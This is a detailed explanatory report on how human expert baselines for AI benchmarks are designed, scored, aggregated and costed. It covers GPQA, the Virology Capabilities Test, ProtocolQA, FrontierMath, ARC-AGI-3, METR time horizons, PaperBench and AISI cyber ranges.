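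SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the virology benchmark that OpenAI and other developers use in their biology assessments. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions about laboratory problems, some of which include images. SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from their own sub-areas and let them use the internet. They scored 22.1% on average.

A model normally answers all 322 questions, so its overall score covers a different mix from the one any single expert faced. SecureBio therefore also compared the model with each expert on the questions that the expert had answered. If expert i answered the set Qᵢ and scored hᵢ, the difference is

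m(Qᵢ) − hᵢ

where m(Qᵢ) is the model's score on the same set. The share of experts for whom this difference is positive is the share that the model beats on their own ground. For OpenAI's o3 model, that share was 94%, although its overall score was only 43.8%.

Expert scores are unreliable when researchers choose questions based on how those same experts answered them. For GPQA's Diamond subset, the 198-question version that developers usually report, researchers mostly kept questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. This probably removed many faulty questions, but it also made the original experts' scores on the subset too high. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%.

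Epoch AI matched the questions to its participants in another way. It chose seven general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt and 16 advanced ones that suited the experts, in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It wanted to compare mathematical reasoning, and a model's breadth of knowledge would give it a large advantage on a random selection of problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that its selection gives people some advantage. The choice is defensible, but the result does not show how one mathematician would do across the whole benchmark.

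### Time, tools and incentives

Each team in the FrontierMath contest had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. That is less than 12 minutes per problem if the whole team works together, or about 50 minutes of one person's time if the members divide the problems. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. The model in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting, usually took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time, citing studies of machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after models had levelled off.

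The teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not contact outsiders or use generative AI. Any recent study needs the ban on generative AI, because a score that experts achieve partly with a chatbot is no longer a human baseline. Organisers can enforce the ban more easily in person than when participants work from home.

The Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Even with the same search engine, though, a model can read a hundred pages in the time a person needs to read one.

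Pay can affect how hard people try and what they try to do. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to the other participants. To rank the teams, it gave two points for each advanced problem solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each subject area in which a team solved anything. The published baseline, however, counted every problem equally. A team that wanted to win would prefer a first success in a new advanced subject, worth three points, to another general problem, worth one. This may have slightly reduced the number of problems the teams solved, and so lowered the baseline.

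### Marking the answers and combining the scores

Strict marking can give experts surprisingly low scores. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Picking a combination at random would succeed about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get credit for only 24% of questions with five statements. The virologists' score of 22.1% therefore does not mean that they knew only a fifth of the material.

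For written answers, McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether human graders knew if an answer came from a person or a model. They also cite evidence that automated graders can recognise answers from related models and mark them more generously. In a comparison with experts, this bias would raise only the model's score. The safest approach is to mix the experts' answers with the model's and have the same grader mark them all.

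Finally, researchers combine the individual scores. They can report a mean, a median, a high percentile, a consensus score, or the share of questions that at least one person in the group solved. The last of these gives the highest result because a question counts as solved even if only one person answers it correctly.

Readers need to know whether an expert score is a median, a consensus or a percentile, and OpenAI's reports are inconsistent about this. In December 2024, OpenAI gave two scores for 19 scientists on the written version of ProtocolQA, a median of 42% and a consensus of 57%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, gives the consensus as 54%. In September, OpenAI again reported 54%, but called it the 80th percentile. Neither report explains the changes. A model that scored 56% would be ahead of a good individual scientist, but whether it was ahead of the group's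 consensus would depend on whether that consensus was 54% or 57%.

The March report also calls the virologists' 22.1% a median, while the September report calls it a mean, as does SecureBio's account. A few very high or low scores can pull a mean well away from the median.

Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of people whom a system outperforms, which is more informative than a single cut-off. They also warn that the uncertainty of the highest score in a sample is hard to quantify. Any claim that a model beats the best expert therefore depends heavily on which people took part.

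### What the experts scored

The table lists the main expert scores next to a model's score on the same version of the test. The model scores come from different years. Where GPT-6 Astra's score is a range, the higher figure includes its refusals as correct.

| Test | People who took it | Answer format | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Had or were pursuing a PhD in the field | One of 4 options | 65% | GPT-4, 39% (2023) |
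| GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | One of 4 options | About 70% | GPT-5.2, 92% (2025) |
| ProtocolQA (LAB-Bench), 108 questions | PhD-level scientists | One of 5 options | About 79% | o1-preview, 81% (2024) |
| Cloning Scenarios (LAB-Bench), 33 questions | PhD-level scientists | One of 5 options | 60% | o1-preview, 39% (2024) |
| ProtocolQA, written version, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory work | Short answer | Median 42%, consensus 57% | GPT-6 Astra, 41–45% (2026) |
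| BioLP-bench | Graduate students | Short answer | Mean 38.4% | o1-preview, 36% (2024) |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 scientists with PhDs | Short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 48–63% (2026) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions | 36 virologists, in their own sub-areas | All true statements | Mean 22.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 56–63% (2026) |
| FrontierMath contest, 23 problems | 8 teams, about 40 people | Exact answer | Team average 19%, any team 35% | o4-mini, 22% (2025) |

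Experts' scores on the biology tests alone range from 22% to 79%, although all of these tests are supposed to require expert knowledge. If a developer reports only that a model scored 50% on an unnamed "expert-level" biology test, readers can't tell whether it did better or worse than experts. A score of 50% would be 29 percentage points below the experts on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, 8 points above the median scientist on the written version, and 28 points above the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test.

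A higher score may also come with a smaller lead over experts. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, 22 points above the expert score, while Astra scored 56% on the virology test, 34 points above the virologists' average.

Expert scores still differ widely between benchmarks after correcting for guessing. If the experts who scored 79% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 74% of the answers. That is still far above the 22% experts scored on the virology test, where guessing adds very little.

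The table mixes means, medians and a high percentile, so it does not precisely rank the tests by difficulty. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, the typical scientist scored at most 36.4% and probably less. The studies also differ in how much help people had, but these differences are unlikely to explain a spread of more than 50 points.

### ProtocolQA in two formats

ProtocolQA has a multiple-choice version from FutureHouse and a written-answer version from OpenAI, so it shows how much results depend on the answer format. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure containing a serious error, along with the poor result, and the person or model has to say how to fix the procedure.

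FutureHouse's experts scored about 79% on the first version. OpenAI's 19 scientists had a median score of 42% on the second, 37 points lower. Lucky guesses can explain only about five of those points, according to the estimate above. Seeing the answer options probably explains much of the rest. A scientist who would not have thought of a fix may recognise it in a list, or find it by ruling out the other four. A strict grader may also give no credit for a written fix that would work but is not in the answer key.

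The two studies differed in format, but they also used different people, who may have had different amounts of time and help, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to format.

The models' scores suggest that format was nevertheless the main cause, because they fell by about as much as the experts' scores. o1-preview scored 81% with options, and in December 2024 OpenAI reported that all its models were below the scientists' median of 42% on the written version. The model's score fell by at least 39 points without the options, although what it knew had not changed. Its position relative to the experts changed much less, from about 2 points ahead to some way behind.

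Comparing only raw scores could badly mislead a reader about whether models have improved. OpenAI reported 81% for o1-preview in 2024 on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find faults in laboratory procedures. In 2026 it reported 41% for the far more capable GPT-6 Astra on a written version with almost the same name. Astra's score on that version was within a point of the median scientist's, or 3 points above it if its refusals count as correct.

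Written tests are not always harder than multiple-choice tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that some test designers have found multiple-choice questions harder when people or models must select several correct options, because a language model can make up for gaps in its knowledge with fluent writing on an open question. They also cite research in which results on multiple-choice tests did not predict results on open-ended ones well. A fixed conversion, such as subtracting 37 points, would therefore not reliably turn an expert score for one format into a score for another.

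### Choices that raise or lower the baseline

On BioLP-bench, which has a similar format to the written ProtocolQA, o1-preview came within about 2 points of the graduate students' average. More experienced scientists might have scored higher, and the model would then be further behind experts than it seemed. Scientists with PhDs had a median score on ProtocolQA only about 4 points above the students' average on BioLP-bench, but the questions were different, so we can't tell from this how much a doctorate raises scores.

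LAB-Bench used better-qualified people but suggests that they would have scored higher with more effort. Both baselines are therefore probably too low. A low baseline errs on the side of caution when a developer wants early warning of dangerous abilities, since the model reaches the expert score sooner, but it is a more serious problem when the developer uses the same figures to advertise its model.

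An expert baseline can also depend on whether researchers count avoidable mistakes. GPQA's experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they identified themselves after seeing the answers. The higher figure is closer to what a careful expert could achieve, but a normal benchmark score doesn't exclude a model's careless errors, so 65% is the fairer comparison.

The FrontierMath contest produced the widest range of baselines from one set of answers. The teams each solved between three and six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), and 19% on average. o4-mini solved five (22%), which Epoch AI regards as roughly level with the teams, given how few problems there were.

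The human score rises to 35% if a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it. This compensates for no team having experts in every subject, but it also gives people up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance in the contest at about 20–30%, between the two scores.

It then tried to estimate a score for the full benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty. About 17% of the contest problems were at the easiest level (Tier 1), 13% at the middle level (Tier 2) and 70% at research level (Tier 3). In the full benchmark, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the human scores at the three levels, the adjusted score is

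0.20h₁ + 0.40h₂ + 0.40h₃

This raised the team average from 19% to about 30%, and the share of questions that at least one team answered correctly from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative baseline for the full benchmark was between 30% and 50%.

The main reason to doubt this adjustment, which Epoch AI raises, is that the same formula gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the contest may have been easier than others at the same level. The contest also had only about three Tier 2 problems, so solving one more or one fewer changes a team's adjusted score by 13 percentage points, compared with four before the adjustment. Because the formula nearly doubled the one score that Epoch AI could check, the upper half of the 30–50% range deserves little confidence.

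Epoch AI later found errors in FrontierMath, which adds to the uncertainty. If some of these errors were in the contest problems, both the teams and the model may have lost marks for correct answers.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems. The contest baseline does not apply to Tier 4 because the contest did not include those problems, but a human baseline is hardly needed when the score is so close to 100%.

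### ARC-AGI-3 and the general public

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games with a human baseline set by people who were not experts. When OpenAI announced Astra, it claimed that the model had beaten this baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *VISTA* describes the study behind the human baseline. It involved 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill or training. Ten people tried each game for the first time, in 90-minute sessions. The recommended limit was 20 minutes per game, and players had to stop after 30. The organisers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

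The human result is built into the score. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains, the organisers count the actions that the AI system needs to complete a level and compare them with a human count. If the human count is H and the system's count is A, the system scores

(H / A)²

for that level, up to a limit of 115%. A system that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. One that needs 12.5 actions scores 64%, so even a modest amount of wasted effort is expensive. A score of 100% on a level means that the system was as efficient as the human baseline, whereas on an ordinary question set it would mean that every answer was correct.

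The baseline for each level is essentially the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, excluding those who gave up or ran out of time. If only four of the ten players completed a level, just two or three of the ten matched or beat the baseline. On difficult levels, the baseline is therefore a harder standard than a typical member of the public would meet. It is still a beginner's standard, because players would presumably need fewer actions after some practice.

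The claim of parity also depends on the set-up. R&D World reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels it completed with a context-management adapter from OpenAI, which helps the model keep track of a long game. Astra scored 99.9% overall with the adapter, but 62.7% on the standard set-up that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses to compare models.

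A public sample is a sensible choice for this benchmark because it is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. The games are new to everyone, so nobody can be an expert in them. Burnell and colleagues likewise propose comparing models' general cognitive abilities with those of a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. A public sample would make little sense for the Virology Capabilities Test, because most people would probably score close to chance and almost any recent model would then appear superhuman.

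The earlier ARC tests had less consistent human data. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original version's private tasks, and that outside researchers tested paid online workers on the public ones. These studies differed in their participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces, and there was no official human score for the hidden tasks used in competitions. The 486 people who played ARC-AGI-3 provide a much more reliable baseline, but only for beginners. ARC Prize cautioned that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are more limited and predictable than open-ended work.

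## Studies that time experts on long tasks

An expert may need a few minutes to answer an exam question, but hours or days to fix a fault in a large program or repeat a published experiment. On tasks this long, people's results depend heavily on how much time they have. Researchers can either time how long people take to reach a set standard or score what they produce within a set time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, has done both.

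### How METR turns human times into a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks from three collections:

- 66 very short questions, such as which of four files is a shell script, that take people up to 30 seconds
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours
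- seven machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each meant to take an expert about eight hours

For the HCAST tasks, METR hired contractors who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. Each task had a target score, and contractors earned bonuses for reaching it and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. (Elsewhere they set the same 286 successes against 558 attempts, a total that includes RE-Bench, which would make the success rate 51%.)

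The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' success better.

Each model then attempts every task, usually about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

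P = σ(β(log T₅₀ − log t))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model would succeed four times out of five:

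T₈₀ = T₅₀ · (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The gap can be wider. In a March note on the reliability of its method, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, while the model's 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes. A reader who sees "a 12-hour horizon" in a model report could miss that the model would fail one in five tasks of little more than an hour.

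A model's success rate can vary widely across tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

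The main advantage of this method is that once METR has timed people on a task, it can place any later model on the same scale, even if the model's developer has never tested an expert. But the horizon relates a model's success rate to the time people took and doesn't account for how often people fail, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily as good as a professional who has eight hours.

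Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to the contractors, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The contractors' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, because many contractors gave up on tasks they could probably have finished. The comparison therefore doesn't show that o3 was a better engineer than the contractors, but the same data give no reliable human success rate to use instead.

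### RE-Bench and PaperBench: the best result in a fixed time

On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. The problems include making a training script run faster without changing what it does and repairing a damaged language model. Such work has no definite end point, so METR counts a model's attempt as successful if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

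Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the experts' average score in 4% of attempts, o1 in 7%, o4-mini in 27% and o3 in 40%. If the experts' scores were spread evenly around that average, about half of the experts would also fall short of it, and o3 would have been close to a typical expert. The experts could also use AI tools, which probably raised their average.

Models have since improved much on these problems. METR's March note lists four RE-Bench tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 matched the experts' average in 0% to 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6 did so in 86% of attempts on one task and in all attempts on the other three. The tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

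*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compared people and a model at several points during much longer work. The task is to reproduce the experiments in a machine-learning paper without looking at the original code. The benchmark has 20 papers, and its grading checklists, which OpenAI wrote with one author of each paper, contain 8,316 requirements in total.

For the human comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, after checking their CVs and giving them a technical test. It collected three attempts at each of four papers, assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours on timesheets. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

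o1 was ahead in the first few hours, while the participants were perhaps still reading the paper. Its score then hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers where the human work lasted 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues note that this pattern, an early lead for the model followed by a human lead, agrees with earlier results on RE-Bench. A report that gave only the scores after three hours would have led to the opposite conclusion about who was better.

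The score also combines quite different achievements:

| What the checklist asks | Best human attempts, 48 hours | o1, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code look correct? | 72.4% | 42.4% |
| Does the required experiment run? | 20.4% | 7.4% |
| Do the results match the paper? | 8.9% | 1.4% |

The human figures cover three papers, while those for o1 seem to cover all 20, so the gaps are approximate. Most of the experts' score came from writing plausible code, and even the best expert reproduced few of the results in 48 hours. So a model that scored 45% would be above this expert baseline but might still be far from able to reproduce a paper.

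The comparison favoured people in some ways. Their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average of three, and they had 12 more hours. They could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so 41.4% does not measure their unaided performance. o1's score also depended heavily on its prompts. Across all 20 papers, it scored 13.2% in OpenAI's standard set-up, partly because it often stopped early, and 24.4% when OpenAI removed its ability to stop and told it to work one step at a time.

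Starace and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that models did not yet outperform the human baseline. That conclusion applies to o1, not to the much stronger models released since.

### Failed attempts and unfamiliar code

METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. One reason Kwa and colleagues give is that measuring how people's chance of success grows with time would require many more attempts. They also argue that many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme added to these failures, because stuck contractors could often earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and starting another task.

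Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish it, in three and five hours, and the other three give up after eight. The recorded length would be 3.9 hours, so a model that solves the task would get credit for about four hours of work, even though most of the people who tried it failed. This matters most on long tasks, where the contractors often succeeded less than half the time.

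Lack of familiarity with the material, by contrast, lengthens the measured times. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers of METR's code and outside contractors took to solve a few real problems from that code. Three problems that each took a maintainer five minutes took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower.

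The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, but much worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times. One five-minute job was to add simple comments to ten files, and the three models METR tested never fully completed it in about 30 attempts.

If the same ratios held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. Four jobs are too few to rely on that range, but the difference is large enough that an "expert" time needs to specify whether the expert knew the code. The contractors were experienced professionals, and they were slow because they did not know it. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

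METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Software must be able to score them, so they have clear goals, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average HCAST or RE-Bench task had about three, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. On HCAST, each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with other tasks of the same length. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could do a software engineer's whole job.

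### Estimated times in place of measured ones

For some tasks, METR has no successful human attempt, because either nobody tried them or everyone who tried failed. A researcher then estimates how long the task would take, sometimes with an expert's advice. In the original study, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated times.

Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The human times for the other 26 are estimates. These long tasks now matter most, because strong models solve nearly all of the shorter ones.

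Kwa and colleagues found early evidence that estimates of task time can be very wrong. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, grouped its problems by how long they thought an engineer would need. METR timed contractors on four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assumed for this group. On two problems from the "1–4 hours" group, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, so the contractors' unfamiliarity with it probably explains part of the error on the easy problems.

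Errors like these can distort the apparent rate of progress. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but only 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' estimates of task times. The later o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Models' horizons therefore seemed to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the low estimates for easy problems caused at least part of this difference.

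METR's March note measures the problem more directly, using tasks that had both an estimate and successful human attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the "true" length, which METR based on the measured times, and about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. The table applies METR's model of these errors to a task listed at eight hours.

| Source of the eight-hour figure | Range that would contain the true length about 80% of the time |
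|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 2 to 31 hours |
| One successful timed attempt | 3 to 22 hours |
| Four successful timed attempts | 5 to 13 hours |

Timing one person is thus only a little better than making a careful estimate, but timing several people is much better. However, METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed. The estimates may be worse for tasks that everyone failed or nobody tried, and those are the tasks for which METR has to rely on estimates.

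Random errors in the listed times also create a bias among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be listed as one of the longest if its time was overestimated. METR thinks the listed times for most of its longest tasks are too long for this reason, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. Ignoring failed attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

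To estimate the effect of errors in the task lengths, METR added more random errors, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading models. In a simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

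METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks and testing software in January. Leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because they include RE-Bench, on which the model did very well.

The fitted curve can also give odd results when a model solves most of the longest tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Those few failures on easy tasks had made the curve's slope shallower, and without them it could fall more steeply.

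In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and the latest models fail relatively few of them. A figure such as 20 or 40 hours is a sign that the model did very well on METR's tasks, but it is not a measured amount of human work.

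Some researchers use no human timing. The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. The horizons closely fit a single smooth trend, but this does not show that the estimates are right. If every task took people three times as long as estimated, every horizon would be three times longer and the trend would be just as smooth. Horizons calculated this way can show how fast models are improving, but they are poor evidence of how models compare with people.

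### A network test with an estimated human time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also calculates time horizons, using cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI has timed experts on over a third of these tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process and produce. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

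AISI also runs larger tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network has no active defences, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected one.

News stories and blogs often report how long a human would take alongside these results. Tokenfeed, a news site, reports that the range takes a human expert about 20 hours. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives AISI's figure as 14 hours and describes it as an estimate. AISI's own report of the results mentions no timed human attempts on the range, and AISI leaves its ranges out of the time-horizon calculation because it has only two.

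Neither number is based on an expert's result, although either one makes the result sound like a comparison with an expert. If AISI's estimate is about as accurate as METR's usually are, the true time for a task estimated at 20 hours could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. Even a perfectly accurate time would not show how often experts succeed. Mythos Preview completed the range in 60% of its attempts, which should be compared with the share of specialists who would complete it with the same tools and a reasonable deadline. That share may not be close to 100%, since METR's experienced contractors often failed more than half the time on its longer tasks.

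## What an expert baseline costs and how many experts it needs

METR paid people to work for hours on single tasks, which makes its kind of baseline expensive. A baseline for an ordinary question test is cheaper, and a reader can estimate the bill. If k experts each answer n questions, take t hours per question and earn w dollars an hour, the cost is

k × n × t × w + recruitment + interface + grading + checking

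OpenAI tested 19 scientists on its written version of ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. If each scientist answered every question, at 10 minutes a question and $100 an hour, they would have worked 342 hours and earned $34,200 in total, before other costs. The time, the pay rate and the number of questions each scientist answered are assumptions, not figures from OpenAI. At half an hour a question, the total pay would be $102,600.

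McCaslin and colleagues give developers a sample paragraph to imitate, in which 15 hypothetical experts each earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours. The total is at most $24,000 before bonuses, so they seem to consider a sum of this size reasonable.

The other costs are harder to estimate. Someone has to find the experts and check that they are qualified, and questions written for models may need a new interface before people can use them. Written answers also have to be marked. Nineteen scientists would produce 2,052 answers, and at two minutes each a grader would need 68 hours, which would cost about $6,800 at the same pay. A multiple-choice test avoids nearly all of the marking cost.

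### Hours and pay in real studies

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic study that reuses METR's data, reports that METR paid contractors on the HCAST tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus $25 to $150 an hour in bonuses. Kwa and colleagues used human attempts that lasted 2,529 hours altogether, nearly all of them on HCAST and RE-Bench. If everyone earned the HCAST rates, base pay alone came to between $126,000 and $253,000.

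About half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed, so METR needed almost nine hours of work for each usable completion time. Even so, Tadepalli reports that only 110 of the 189 tasks in the full HCAST set had at least one successful attempt.

Measuring the longest tasks properly would cost about as much again. Suppose METR wanted four successes on each of the 26 long tasks that have only estimated times, half of all attempts failed, and every attempt took 12 hours. METR would then need 208 attempts taking 2,496 hours, which would cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour.

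The table sets METR's study beside three others.

| Study | Human work | Pay | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 2,529 hours | $50–100 an hour (published for HCAST) | $126,000–253,000 before bonuses |
| PaperBench, best attempt at each of four papers | 168 hours | $100 an hour (assumed) | $16,800 |
| FrontierMath contest | About 180 hours | Prizes (published) | $6,000 |
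| ARC-AGI-3 | Up to 729 hours | $25 an hour (assumed) | Up to $18,000 |

The PaperBench hours include time when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, but leave out the eight attempts that OpenAI stopped after a week. The FrontierMath total is based on the assumption that each winning team shared one prize, and the ARC-AGI-3 hours are based on the assumption that each of the 486 players had one 90-minute session.

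Specialists with deep knowledge of the material cost more. In another METR study, experienced developers earned $150 an hour for work on their own software projects, according to Tadepalli.

When a benchmark consists of questions, the time each question takes can affect the cost more than the hourly rate does. Experts typically need 10 to 60 minutes for a problem in Cloning Scenarios, so one person would need 5.5 to 33 hours for its 33 questions, which would cost $550 to $3,300 at $100 an hour. The non-specialists who attempted GPQA spent over half an hour on each question. At that pace, one person would need about 100 hours for the 198 questions in the Diamond subset, and few professionals would agree to that at a normal rate.

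Having every expert answer every question is expensive. If all 36 virologists in the Virology Capabilities Test had answered all 322 questions at 10 minutes each, they would have worked 1,932 hours, at a cost of $193,200 at $100 an hour. Collecting three answers to each question would take 161 hours and cost $16,100 at the same rates.

### The cost of running a model on the same test

Models are usually much cheaper to test than experts. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 at one PaperBench paper cost $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, plus $66 a paper for automated grading. A person who worked on one paper for 48 hours at $100 an hour would cost $4,800. Three people on each of the 20 papers would cost $288,000, which probably explains why OpenAI collected human attempts on only four. Starace and colleagues estimated that human grading takes 12 hours per attempt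 at $100 an hour, which would add about $1,200 each time.

The price of a model's attempt has since fallen. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average costs of about $5 to $55 per PaperBench task, depending on the model and set-up. A full evaluation costs about $832 with the paper's grading method, and the paper still describes that cost as a real limit on repeating the test at scale.

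The cost difference is larger on a test with short answers. Even at $1 an answer, which is a high estimate, a model would answer the 108 ProtocolQA questions for $108, while one scientist would cost $1,800.

However, a developer pays for the experts only once but pays for model runs with every new model. *ReproBridge* (2026), which prepares 36 machine-learning papers for AI systems to reproduce, reports an average cost of $1,726 for a round of Sonnet 5 runs on the unprepared material. It treats collecting human results as a separate cost of developing the benchmark. A $34,200 baseline used for 20 models costs $1,710 per model, about the same as one of those rounds.

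### Few questions and few experts

A short test gives an imprecise score, whoever takes it. If someone gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 39.4% on 41 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 54%. With 400 questions, the interval would be 35% to 44%. The interval shows how precisely the score estimates performance on similar questions, provided the test questions are a fair sample of them.

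Experts also differ from one another, so the average of a small group may be far from the average of the profession. If the standard deviation of their scores is s, the margin of error on the mean of k experts is

t · s/√k

Here t is a multiplier from statistical tables. It is close to 2 for large groups and higher for small ones, because a small group also gives a less reliable estimate of how much experts' scores vary. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points and the same time and pay as the ProtocolQA example.

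| Experts | Margin of error on their mean (95%) | Pay for 108 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±37 points | $5,400 |
| 5 | ±19 points | $9,000 |
| 10 | ±11 points | $18,000 |
| 19 | ±7 points | $34,200 |
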